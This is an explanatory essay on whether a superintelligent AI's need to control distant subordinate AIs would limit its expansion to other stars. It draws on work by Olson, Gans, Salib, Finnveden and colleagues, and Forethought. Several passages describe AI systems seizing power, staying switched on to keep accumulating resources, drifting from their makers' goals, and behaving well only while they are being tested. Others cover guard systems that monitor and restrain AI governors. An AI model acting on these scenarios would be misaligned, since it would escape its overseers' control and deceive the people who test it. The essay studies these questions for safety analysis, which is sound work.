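# Would the need to control its subordinates limit a superintelligence's expansion through the universe?

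## The question, the distances and the terms

A superintelligent agent is a single AI system, or a tightly unified group of them, that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and pursues its own goals. People who speculate about such agents often expect them to spread to other stars, because extra matter and energy help with almost any long-term goal. The physicist Jay Olson describes this reasoning in *Capturing the cosmos*, though he thinks a human cult is more likely to start such an expansion. Most proposals rely on self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. Olson thinks these probes pose large engineering problems but don't require exotic physics.

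A contributor to a worldbuilding forum, a website where people work out the details of invented worlds, posted a question titled *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*. The contributor imagines "the Ruler", a rational superintelligence that has received or taken control of the civilisation that made it. The Ruler cannot run efficient operations far from home without leaving some decisions to agents located there, and it must leave more of them as the operations become larger, more distant and more complex. It therefore has to engineer new intelligent agents ("minions") to serve it there, and it may be unable to trust them.

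The contributor deliberately leaves the Ruler's final goals open, so the question applies whether or not its makers succeeded in making it friendly to them. The contributor also sets aside conflicts within the Ruler to focus on its relation to what it builds. Although the question appeared on a forum for fiction, the contributor means it as a real-life scenario, possibly within the next few centuries.

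### Delegation, from a holiday flat to a star system

A minion, or subordinate, here means any AI system that the agent sets to work for it. Some subordinates would be copies, which start with the same software and stored state as the agent. Others would be new designs, perhaps much simpler than the agent. A successor is a new or improved system that takes over tasks or authority from the system that built it. A colony is an outpost in another star system or galaxy, run by subordinates. It might go through a great many successors in a million years.

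Economists know a humbler version of the Ruler's difficulty as the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, needs another to act on its behalf, and the other has interests of its own and knows things that the principal cannot see. Take someone who owns a flat abroad and pays a caretaker to look in every week. The caretaker would sometimes rather stay at home, and it is the caretaker who writes the reports. From a thousand miles away an honest report and an invented one read exactly the same. (Economists call the caretaker the "agent", which is unfortunate, because in the forum question the superintelligent agent is the principal.)

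The owner can look for a caretaker who cares about the flat, pay a neighbour to check, or threaten to stop the wages. These are all forms of control, which for the Ruler means a principal's ability to ensure that its subordinates act as it wants, whether through their goals, by supervision or by force. Loyalty is narrower, and means a subordinate's lasting disposition to pursue its principal's goals, even when it is not watched. A caretaker who turns up only when the neighbour is around is controlled to some extent, but is not loyal.

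Autonomy, a separate property, is the range of decisions that a subordinate makes without asking its principal. If a pipe bursts, the owner wants the caretaker to call a plumber at once rather than write a letter and wait for instructions. A loyal and competent caretaker can safely have a great deal of autonomy. Narrow autonomy protects the owner against a dishonest caretaker, but the flat could flood while the caretaker waits for a reply.

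A superintelligent principal differs from a landlord in two ways. It designs its subordinates, including their goals, which a landlord cannot do with a caretaker. Its subordinates may also be so far away that news of a problem arrives long after it is too late to act.

### How long an answer takes

No signal travels faster than light. The light delay is the time a signal needs to cover a distance at that speed. A principal responding to a distant problem must wait one light delay for the report to arrive and another for its response to get there.

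Communication delay hardly matters at the Moon's distance. Light takes 1.3 seconds each way, and ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017) describes the resulting gap of almost three seconds in conversations between Apollo astronauts and Mission Control.

Communicating with Mars is already awkward. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, an analysis for NASA by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, puts the longest one-way delay at about 22 minutes, so an astronaut could wait about 44 minutes for an answer from Earth. Roughly every 26 months the Sun also interrupts radio contact, for about twelve days on average under the assumption used in the analysis. The shortest one-way delay is around four minutes, according to *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, which the European Space Agency (ESA) published on the eve of the Curiosity rover's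 landing in August 2012. The delay for that landing was 13 minutes and 48 seconds. If ESA's own Mars orbiter had reported a fault, a correction could not have reached it for nearly half an hour, which is enough time for an entire landing. ESA's engineers therefore load the orbiter's commands in advance and have given it a good deal of autonomy.

Beyond the solar system, messages take years rather than minutes. NASA puts Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, 4.25 light years away, so a question and its answer would take eight and a half years. The disk of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across according to CUNY's *Optional Supplementary Chapter*, a university text on galaxies, and some 120,000 according to Scientific American. An exchange from one edge to the other would therefore take between 200,000 and 240,000 years. Andromeda, the nearest big galaxy, is 2.5 million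 light years away, so an exchange would take five million years. A probe must first travel there, more slowly than light, before it can report anything, so Olson warns anyone funding such a project not to expect even a snapshot from there for at least five million years.

### Colonies that could never report back

Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and about fifty smaller galaxies together in what astronomers call the Local Group, and colonies inside it could exchange messages indefinitely. Farther out, a ship could reach some galaxies from which its messages would never get home.

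*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) explains why a signal from Earth can reach only part of the universe. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and under the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating. In the long run, the distances between groups will double about every 12 billion years. A light signal travelling to another group keeps its speed while the gap ahead of it widens. Cosmologists factor out the expansion by using comoving distance, which measures how far away each galaxy is today. Measured this way, a light signal slows down as the universe ages, and the total distance it will ever cover is finite. A signal that leaves Earth now can eventually reach galaxies that are up to 16.5 billion light years away today, but none farther than that.

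The outward trip and the reply must together fit within the 16.5 billion light years. If a ship travels at almost the speed of light to a galaxy 8.2 billion light years away and immediately signals home, the trip and the signal each use half the total, and the message only just arrives. A ship that goes farther can still found colonies for about another eight billion light years, but nothing it sends from there will ever reach home.

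Slower ships change the sums, and Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gives a formula for them. Write *v* for the speed of the ships as a fraction of the speed of light, and *R* for the distance to the colony. While the ship is under way, light could have covered a distance of *R*/*v*. After that the colony and its home exchange *n* messages in turn, the colony sending first, and each message uses up a further *R*. The largest distance at which *n* messages are possible therefore satisfies

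*R*/*v* + *nR* = 16.5 billion light years,

which gives *R* = 16.5*v* / (1 + *nv*). (Olson works with 16.6, a difference too small to matter.) If the colonies fill a sphere, the share of its volume within that distance is 1/(1 + *nv*)³.

Olson focuses mostly on *n* = 1, where a colony can report home once. For control, *n* = 2 matters at least as much, because supervision from home requires at least that the colony can send a report and receive an order based on it. The table gives the formula's results for three speeds. Distances are in billions of light years, and shares of the total settled volume are in brackets.

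| Speed of the ships | Farthest colony | Farthest colony that can report home | Farthest colony that can get an answer to its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost light speed | 16.5 | 8.2 (12.5%) | 5.5 (4%) |
| Half of light speed | 8.2 | 5.5 (30%) | 4.1 (12.5%) |
| A fifth of light speed | 3.3 | 2.8 (58%) | 2.4 (36%) |

With the fastest ships, colonies in seven-eighths of the settled volume could never send a message home, and those in about 96 per cent of it could never receive an order that responded to anything they had reported. Slow ships leave a larger share of colonies in touch, but only because they reach a much smaller volume. Home could still send messages to a colony past the reporting limit if they left early enough to arrive, but it would have no reports from the colony to guide them.

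Nearby galaxies could exchange far more messages. Olson calculates that NGC 300, a galaxy just outside the Local Group at about six million light years, could exchange some 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, counting both directions. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the figure is around 70 over the whole future of the universe. Ord estimates that the Local Group will be permanently cut off from its neighbours about 150 billion years from now.

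All of this depends on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate. Ord says that the standard model is not settled science, although the measurements he cites are consistent with it. If the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no limit to how many galaxies light could reach, and every colony's report would eventually get home, though after an enormous delay. Whatever dark energy turns out to be, sending a question to the far side of the Milky Way and getting an answer would still take about 200,000 years.

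### What "limited" could mean

Two people can agree that the need for control would limit expansion and have very different futures in mind.

The forum contributor's own hypothesis is that expansion might never start. In this view, a rational Ruler by default stays in or near its home system, within the region it can supervise directly, and sends out at most some probes without minds of their own.

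Expansion might also start and then stop at some radius. Olson describes a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in its home galaxy. Colonies that can never signal home are worthless to it but still take resources to found, so it would presumably stop at the reporting limit. Fear of disloyalty plays no part in this example. An agent that insisted on supervising its colonies, not just hearing from them, would have to stop sooner.

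Expansion might also go ahead more slowly, and a rule that causes short delays near home could come close to a ban on the scale of the galaxy. Suppose every colony had to ask home for permission before it launched the next ship, and the ships moved outwards five light years at a time. Near home, each step would involve a wait of about ten years. At 50,000 light years, the wait would be 100,000 years per step, and the frontier would need about 500 million years to get that far. Ships that flew at a fifth of light speed without asking permission would take 250,000 years, plus construction time.

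Finally, expansion might go just as far and as fast, but with part of each colony's resources used for control. A colony that used a tenth of its energy to watch its own systems would have nine-tenths left for whatever the agent wanted done there. An astronomer looking for signs of such a civilisation might not notice the difference, but it would matter a good deal to the agent whether control took closer to one per cent of its resources or ninety.

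The forum question has three main answers. The first is that a superintelligent agent would expand only as far as it could control its subordinates, since it could not rely on them beyond that distance. The second is that the agent could staff each colony with subordinates that stay loyal without supervision from home, so it would lose little by expanding. The third is that expansion would continue even after the agent had lost control, because colonies with changed goals would have their own reasons to settle the next star.

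## The case that a superintelligence would stay within reach of its own control

Answers from home would take years to reach even the nearest star, so any subordinate the Ruler sent there would have to govern on its own. The forum contributor thinks a rational Ruler would consider what such a subordinate could do and decide not to send it. This follows even if rebellion is unlikely, as long as the Ruler cannot rule it out and would lose everything if it happened.

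### The Ruler's reasoning

People building AI today worry about controlling something cleverer than themselves, whereas the Ruler has the advantage that it can send something simpler than itself. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion* concedes this advantage but argues that it doesn't last. The Ruler's own history shows that minds of roughly human intelligence can build a superintelligence. A subordinate clever enough to manage a star system's industry is probably at that level already. It would have a star's energy and thousands of years in which to build a more complicated mind, and the Ruler would be safe only until it did.

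The contributor gives two reasons to doubt that a planet's governor would stay loyal. The first, which the contributor acknowledges is a guess, is that any agent sophisticated enough to lead a planet may need an internal reward system, something like dopamine in humans, that fundamentally conflicts with the goals of every other agent, including its maker. The second and better reason is that the relative peace among humans may depend on their ability to hurt each other, as in nuclear deterrence. If so, that peace provides little evidence about how a governor would behave once nobody could reach it.

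Perhaps humans do have some inborn trustworthiness that the Ruler could copy. The contributor answers that evolution spent an immense amount of computation on producing it. Even if the relevant part of the genome came to only a kilobyte, finding that kilobyte would be an enormous task. (A kilobyte can take 2^8000 different values, although a superintelligence would presumably have a better method than trying them all.)

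Loyal governors would bring problems too. The most important messages between a colony and its home would concern wars and meetings with unknown species, which is also when somebody would have a reason to interfere with the signal. The contributor supposes that quantum encryption could stop tampering in transit but not jamming. A governor whose signal was jammed would have to make its most important decisions without consulting home.

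Force is a poor substitute for trust when controlling subordinates at these distances. The contributor imagines a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output, powering a beam weapon aimed at neighbouring stars. News of a revolt at Proxima would take more than four years to reach the weapon, and the beam would take another four to get there. The rebels could use those years to build their own weapon. In the contributor's worst case, unstoppable beams travel in both directions.

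Against all this the Ruler has to set a gain that may amount to almost nothing for hundreds of millions of years. A small sum shows how much depends on that. Suppose that what the Ruler has at home is worth *V* to it, that successful expansion would add *G*, and that *p* is the chance of its subordinates turning on it and taking everything. Staying at home leaves it with *V*, if we ignore other dangers. Expanding gives it (1 − *p*)(*V* + *G*) on average, which is the better bet whenever

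*p* < *G* / (*V* + *G*).

If the Ruler cares so little about the far future that *G* is worth a hundredth of *V*, it should stay at home unless the risk is below about one per cent. If *G* is worth ninety-nine times *V*, it should accept any risk below 99 per cent. The argument therefore works for a Ruler that is impatient or can almost satisfy its goals in its home system, but it is very weak for a patient Ruler that wants as much as possible of something. The contributor partly concedes this, saying that a Ruler might be more expansive if some final goal partly outweighed its interest in power and security.

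A Ruler that stayed would also have to stop everyone else from leaving, since a ship launched by someone else could found an equally dangerous colony. The contributor suspects that the region the Ruler could safely supervise might be much smaller than the solar system.

### Probes that might turn on their makers

In the early 1980s, physicists and astronomers argued about a similar danger in debates about alien civilisations. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) recounts how the physicist Frank Tipler used John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines to strengthen an older claim that if even one civilisation had decided to send out probes, they should have reached every star by now.

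Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would not build such probes. Nicholson and Forgan (2013) summarise their reasoning in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*. Each replication could introduce an error, and some errors could change a probe's goals. A changed probe could still replicate, so it could spread through the galaxy like a cancer and perhaps destroy the life that its makers had sent it to find. Copying errors alone could cause this, without any rebellion or cunning by the probes.

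Gregory Benford, of the University of California, Irvine, had already made a milder proposal in a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* in March 1982. He expected cosmic rays to alter the machines steadily, whatever template they copied from. They might then compete with their makers for raw materials in other systems, or one might return deranged and attack the planet that built it. Benford thought that a society able to plan a thousand-year research programme would foresee this and keep any machines it launched in the neighbourhood, which he guessed meant within a few hundred parsecs. At that distance, about a thousand light years, a question and its answer could take two thousand years. Benford's "control" is therefore much looser than the Ruler's.

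According to Nicholson and Forgan, Tipler answered the worry about mutation by arguing that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. Living things have still evolved defences against malignant mutations, and human electronics already has safeguards against corrupted data, so the designers of a probe could probably do at least as well. Nicholson and Forgan think that Keith Wiley's later defence of the probes, from 2011, overstates its case in places. Wiley compared the number of probe replications with the number of cell divisions in a human body, but a single probe would itself contain a great many cell-like components as well as complex software. Nicholson and Forgan still conclude that fear of mutation would not deter every civilisation.

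That conclusion matters more for Tipler's question than for the Ruler's. A single reckless civilisation could fill the galaxy, so Sagan and Newman's argument holds only if every civilisation is prudent. The Ruler only has to decide for itself, and it could reasonably decline a risk that others would take.

### A government that bans colonies

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar ban through a political argument. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, begins with how human governance has grown. Foragers enforced norms within a band, farming societies enforced laws over larger populations, and today's states enforce many global norms through local laws. People seldom give up governing something, even when they govern it badly (his example is the war on drugs). Hanson therefore thinks much stronger global government is likely within a few centuries.

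Hanson expects such a government to have many problems to manage. Futurists already want global rules to restrain economic competition, population growth and the drift of their descendants' values away from their own. Artificial life would speed up natural selection and make these problems more pressing. Even if the government succeeded and its subjects valued the results, an independent colony could undo them. It could let its population explode, adopt new values or allow competition that ruins industries at home. It would also lower the status of the people who run the central government, which Hanson counts as another motive for preventing independent colonies.

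The government could try to control its colonies tightly, but it could hardly approve every distant decision in advance, and the colonists could not take part in government as equals without greatly slowing it down. Hanson adds that one lasting failure could outweigh all the successes, because if a thousand colonies obey and the next one starts to expand freely, its descendants can go on expanding. The problem gets worse with more colonies, greater distances and better technology, so the government may find it simplest to ban colonies beyond some manageable limit.

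Hanson predicts this but does not recommend it. He suggests the conflict between authorities who enforce the ban and rebels who try to evade it as material for storytellers. He also points out that a civilisation kept small by the ban would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had expanded. But that meeting might be a billion years away, and he doubts that it would matter much compared with more immediate worries.

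Hanson's government might find a ban harder to enforce than the Ruler would, but it also has more motives to impose one. It has millions of subjects with reasons to leave and must stop all of them forever, so a single failure could defeat the ban. A superintelligence that designed everything around it might have no would-be emigrants to restrain. But it would also have no officials worried about their status, and no competing industries to protect unless it had chosen to have them. The Ruler would still share the government's fear of permanent value drift, and distance would still hamper every remedy except a ban.

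### Gans's model of an AI that declines power

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, came to the question through a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up converting the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017), Gans says that this story had always bothered him and that an economist ought to be able to formalise it. He uses a model to examine whether the AI would ever acquire the power it has in the story.

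In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) starts with a population of humans and one AI. He ranks the humans by strength, from 0 to 1, and a human of strength *s* owns resources *f*(*s*). The AI begins with nothing and turns whatever it gets into paperclips. Gans borrows his definition of power from the "jungle" economy of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, which has no laws or contracts. A stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything, and weaker agents cannot band together. An AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources therefore ends up with everything.

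Gans next makes the AI earn its strength. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) and brings in the belongings of everyone weaker, so the AI chooses the *y* that maximises

∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

Suppose that everybody owns the same amount, that all resources add up to 1, and that *c*(*y*) = *y*²/4. An AI that climbs halfway takes 1/2, uses up 1/16 and keeps 7/16. If it climbs to the top, it takes everything, uses up 1/4 and keeps 3/4. The AI always gains by continuing, because overtaking the next human uses up less than that human owns. Gans writes this condition as *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for every *s*. When it holds, the paperclip catastrophe happens.

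He then assumes that an AI can improve only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, because specialists learn faster than generalists. He also assumes that gaining power takes specialised abilities. The paperclip AI now has to build and switch on another AI that specialises in gaining power, instead of simply growing stronger itself.

If a paperclip AI switches on an AI that specializes in gaining power, it may face what Gans calls a control problem. This arises when the new AI has different interests from its maker, is stronger than its maker, and wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker hold combined. The power specialist meets all three conditions. It wants only power, so it spends every resource on getting more and gives none to the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI can foresee that it will make no paperclips if it switches the specialist on and some if it doesn't, so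 it leaves the specialist off.

The paperclip AI can, however, control a research specialist, which might work out how to make paperclips from wood. The specialist has no power of its own, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The specialist also would not secretly build a power specialist, because it would face the same danger as the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI therefore gets better at making paperclips but remains powerless, and has to trade for its metal.

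In a jungle, the humans could rob a powerless AI, so it makes some paperclips only if they already have all they want or respect property rights, which the jungle lacks. The Ruler doesn't have this problem, because it already dominates its home and keeps what it has by doing nothing. Gans says that the result extends to a maker that already has power, provided that becoming the most powerful would benefit it as it does in the example above.

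Gans acknowledges that his result depends on the assumption that improvement requires a separate AI. If one integrated system could grow more powerful while keeping its original goal, it would never have to trust another agent, and the catastrophe would return. He leaves open whether such a system is possible. *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2026, more than eight years after Gans first circulated it.

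A superintelligence expanding to other stars would need separate systems there, even if it could improve itself without any, because it cannot run a distant colony from home in any detail. That satisfies half of the assumption. The other half is that the separate system has a different goal, which distance does not guarantee. Gans assumes this difference by making the specialist care only about power, but a Ruler would presumably tell its governor to care about whatever the Ruler cares about.

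Gans considers this objection too. Suppose the paperclip AI orders its specialist to gather power, hand over the proceeds and stop. The specialist can never be quite certain that the job is finished, and switching itself off is irreversible. It therefore stays on while there is some chance that its maker will need it again, and keeps accumulating power while there is some chance that it will need more. It may use up resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. This is a real problem for a subordinate with a narrow task, but much less of one for a governor that shares the Ruler's whole goal, because the governor would also count the wasted resources as a loss.

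### Salib on why AI would not improve itself

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks sharing a goal is harder than it sounds. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) tries to avoid relying on Gans's assumptions, which he finds contestable. He applies the usual reasons for fearing advanced AI to an AI that is considering whether to build a better one. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, and whatever its goal, it has reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Its maker, human or not, will also find it hard to give it exactly the intended goal. AI researchers call this difficulty the alignment problem.

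Salib argues that an AI may not get a successor that shares its values by reusing the formula its own makers trained it with, because the AI may not value what that formula rewards. Suppose that humans reward an AI for making paperclips, and it happens to make them by bending metal. It may come to value the bending itself. If it later trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, which is what the training rewarded, but the first AI wanted bent metal and would now have to compete with a more capable system for the metal supply.

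Researchers have seen small versions of this, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, and it learned to collect every key. When the researchers put it somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half were now useless. A system can therefore learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but we can't infer from this example how often that would happen when a superintelligence trained its own systems.

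Salib thinks that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the result. He thinks seeing the danger is easiest, because most people can follow the argument for it, while only a few can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore see the danger before it could remove it, and would prefer to stay at roughly human ability until it had solved alignment.

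This argument doesn't fit the Ruler well, because the Ruler is far past that point. Salib expects that superhuman AIs, if humans built them directly, would probably solve alignment before humans did and then build still more capable systems. His AI would have no reason to keep waiting once the problem was solved. A participant in the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* describes a sequence that suits the stay-at-home case better, in which an AI could seize control of the planet while it still had no way to build a stronger successor with exactly its own goals. That AI would have a planet to lose and no successor it could trust. But it would hold back only until it learned how to build one, and it might have millions of years to learn.

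### Sending a copy

Salib's argument is also about building something better, which a colony may not need. The Ruler could send a copy of itself. Copying involves no new training, so it cannot go wrong in the way that produced the casting enthusiast, and a copy that wants what the Ruler wants does not meet Gans's condition that their interests differ. Humans cannot copy a human mind into a machine, so they have to trust a very different kind of mind produced by training.

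Salib addresses the possibility of copies, but his answer depends on what the original wants. If its goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy wants the metal for itself and the original has created a competitor. He thinks such goals are the likely default, because training rewards a system for what it does and not for what happens in the world at large. If the goal is instead to have as much bent metal as possible, whoever bends it, the copies have no reason to compete. Salib grants in a footnote that the goals of two AIs are perfectly correlated if both get credit for every paperclip in the universe. The forum contributor likewise allows that an AI with strictly external goals might be willing to let copies of itself loose.

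Even then the copies could get in one another's way. The contributor notes that each would have its own view of events and its own judgement of them, and expects some "healthy confrontation". Nicholson and Forgan's simulations contain an example that involves no disloyalty. Their probes were flawless copies, and each always knew where all the others had been and were going, but the simple rules by which they chose their next stars made the last stars take much longer to explore than necessary.

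The Ruler could also inspect its subordinate, because it would have complete access to the code and stored state of anything it built, as well as its own. Human researchers have this access to their own AI systems and still don't fully understand them. Salib stresses that a trained system's goals are scattered across billions of parameters that nobody can yet read. But a superintelligence might read them better or avoid the difficulty. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that an AI might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. They expect AIs that can improve themselves to build such systems.

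The Ruler could also test the intended governor before launching anything, by running copies of it through millions of simulated colonies with jammed signals, hostile neighbours and long silences from home. It could then discard any design that misbehaved. Humans can test AI systems too, but a mind far cleverer than its testers might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. This would be less of a risk for the Ruler, because the governor would be no cleverer than the Ruler itself.

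All this removes much of the case for staying at home. It is no longer plausible that the Ruler would be as helpless against its governors as humans would be against the Ruler. But copying, inspection and testing show only what a governor is like when it leaves. It will then spend perhaps millions of years learning things the Ruler never learned, repairing itself and building successors, in conditions that the simulations may have missed. The Ruler might reasonably distrust what its copy will become, even if it trusts the copy it sends out.

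The Ruler also could not count on the governor to notice and undo a change in its own goals. In the shorter version of his paper, Salib points out that a successor with altered goals would want to preserve them. He thinks an AI might conceivably predict such a change just before it happened and stop in time, but doubts it could do so unless it could read its own goals and watch them closely. If the governor did not stop the change in time, the Ruler would have to learn of it from the governor's reports.

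## The case that control can be sent out with each colony

The Ruler could try to control its colonies without needing reports from their governors. If whatever keeps a colony loyal travels on the ship, the Ruler never has to send commands, and a colony four billion light years away is no harder to control than one at Proxima. One proposal is to give every colony the same goal and ensure it never changes. Another is to let the colonists want almost anything but put a guard over them.

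### The same goal in every colony

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue one goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They mostly leave aside whether anyone would build such an institution. The institution they describe is something like a world government staffed by AI systems. The argument applies at least as well to a Ruler, because its goal and staff are already software.

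Governments have always had to work through people, who die and want things for themselves. Many regimes have fallen because the army or the security services led a coup, or stood by while somebody else did. An institution whose soldiers and clerks all share its goals would not fall that way. It could also keep copies of its staff and records in many places, so that no local accident could destroy them all.

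On this view, distance has little effect on control. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring systems and stay in touch, with delays of a few years. One that filled the galaxy and went on to others could not keep in such close contact, but the paper calls this "perfectly consistent with lock-in". If each expedition leaves with stable goals, it will stay true to the original civilisation without messages from home.

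Loyal colonies could still end up pursuing the same goal differently. Suppose the Ruler wants as many theorems proved as possible. One colony starts computing at once, while another saves its fuel until the universe is colder and each calculation uses less energy. Their ships then meet at a star that both want. Finnveden and colleagues would have every expedition carry the same perfectly preserved procedure for settling such disputes. They don't specify the procedure, but it might involve waking several fresh copies of the original governor, showing them both colonies' records and following the majority's decision. Both colonies would accept the decision because doing so was one of the goals they were sent out with.

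A colony whose goals had changed would have no such reason, so the scheme works only if the goals stay stable. Error correction can keep the stored goal intact, but a system that goes on learning might still come to want something else, and the authors admit that they cannot rule out every source of such drift. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop all change. A governor in a new star system couldn't do that, at least at first. Leaving aliens aside, the authors still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

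### An easier problem than the one AI companies face

Somebody still has to give the governor the right goal before it leaves. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this alignment problem is unsolved and could be very difficult, but they think an institution that already dominates its world faces an easier version than today's developers do.

A dominant institution can spend fifty years studying one AI system before using it, because it can forbid rival systems. A company that waited that long would lose to competitors that didn't. The institution can also make do with less capable systems, since human-level AI may be enough to keep it stable. And the AI's goal may only need to be close to the intended one. For example, a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction could judge some borderline cases differently from its makers and still stop every flagrant one.

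All this helps the Ruler more while it is designing governors at home than after they leave. In a distant colony, only the governor can forbid a rival mind, so the forum contributor's worry that governors might build cleverer minds still applies there. A governor that shared the Ruler's goal would avoid building anything it couldn't trust, but this again assumes that it still shares the goal. Human-level governors might also do badly against aliens, the main exception the paper makes to its argument. The paper cites models suggesting that we probably won't see any aliens for billions of years.

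A nearly right goal also works much better for preventing things than for producing them. If the Ruler wants bent metal, it might get galaxies of cast metal, which could be worthless to it.

### Should a governor decide or ask?

Suppose the owner of the flat abroad wants it kept as her grandmother would have liked it, and a tenant asks to paint the kitchen orange. One kind of caretaker has come to share the grandmother's taste and decides for himself. Another has no opinion about orange and wants only to do what the owner would say, so he phones her.

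*AGI and Lock-in* describes both designs and tentatively suggests that an institution with a very complex goal would prefer subordinates that consult an interpreter of the goal over subordinates that each rely on their own understanding of it. The interpreter can think hard about a question and give every subordinate the same answer, while subordinates relying on their own understanding might reach different answers and come into conflict. Subordinates that consult an interpreter are also easier to check. The interpreter knows its own rulings, so it can test how well a subordinate predicts them, and then it only has to find out whether the subordinate intends to follow them. Checking whether a subordinate has absorbed the whole goal is much vaguer. The drawback is that everything depends on one interpreter, which could go wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several interpreters and making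 them settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

They recommend this only as far as the speed of light allows, and most colonies would be too far away to consult an interpreter at home. But they also propose storing a goal as one or more complete minds, which the institution can start up afresh whenever it meets a hard case. Each expedition could carry one, so a governor could consult a copy of the Ruler as it was on the day the ship left. This loses part of the advantage of consulting home, because two colonies that described a case differently could get different rulings, and neither would know until they made contact.

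### A guard on every probe

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, starts from a messier future in which many different people set off with their AI systems to found many different societies. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people against attack.

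Such a government usually punishes people after they break the law. Forethought thinks this would fail between galaxies. If somebody conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each would prefer to leave the effort to another. A footnote credits Kevin Kohler with observing that historical empires could hold together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to Proxima takes about seventeen times as long.

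Forethought therefore wants every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent guard, the "nightwatchman", so that enforcement is already in place wherever colonists settle. The guard would enforce a short code: colonists must respect property rights, must not do anything that could destroy the universe, and must not create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise they could govern themselves however they like. The guard might also collect taxes for public goods, and it could enforce contracts between people in different star systems if they asked it to.

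To enforce the code, the guard must remain stronger than everything else in the colony. It monitors the growth of industry and the creation of any new superintelligence, which must be either loyal to the guard or unable to interfere with it. The guard or a trusted delegate also audits how the colonists use their computers and other resources.

When the colony builds its own probes, the guard lets each one leave only with a copy of the guard on board. It also blocks launches that break rules against racing, so that colonists don't waste a star's energy grabbing territory slightly sooner. As long as no guard fails, guards spread as far as the colonists do.

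Forethought would allow exceptions for probes that are very slow or cannot replicate. But a guard must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory or is advanced enough to trigger a cosmic catastrophe. A guard that set out later might never catch up with a disloyal colony's ships, or the colony might be stronger than the guard by the time it arrived.

People at home can still change the rules. If they voted for a new prohibition, or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, they would send a message, and each guard would adopt the change when the message arrived. Eventually, no message will be able to reach the most distant colonies. Forethought doesn't expect this to matter much for safety, because it thinks scientists will probably have worked out which catastrophes are physically possible before the ships leave.

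The guards would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought asks for "100% reliability", by which it means an expected number of failures well below one across all civilisations and the whole future. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least a million billion systems. To keep the expected number of failures to one hundredth, each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be below one in a hundred million billion. Forethought concedes that nobody can achieve perfect reliability today, but thinks backups, error correction and software mathematically proven correct may make it possible.

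The Ruler might have no unruly settlers, but it could use the same arrangement, with a governor to run each colony and a guard to watch the governor. The governor has to keep learning, but the guard only has to recognise and stop a short list of forbidden acts. The guard would also be there from the first day, before the governor could build a stronger mind in secret.

A guard cannot make a colony useful, though, because a governor could obey every rule and still produce nothing the Ruler wants. The guard would also be the strongest thing in the star system, with nobody above it. If it could never be quite sure it was strong enough, it might keep gathering power, like the specialist in Gans's model.

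### Where the idea came from

Forethought took the proposal from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The scenario's main recommendation is to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its supplement on space governance also suggests, in passing, requiring a "nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence) on all colonising probes to stop colonies from seizing space resources that belong to others. Forethought's version gives this ASI a much larger role.

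According to Forethought, neither group claims to have had the idea first. Forethought quotes an earlier forum comment by Avi Parrack, who imagined a highly capable but verifiably restrained system of enforcement. It also says that people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had been considering similar ideas for some time. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guard for the Earth, possibly as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

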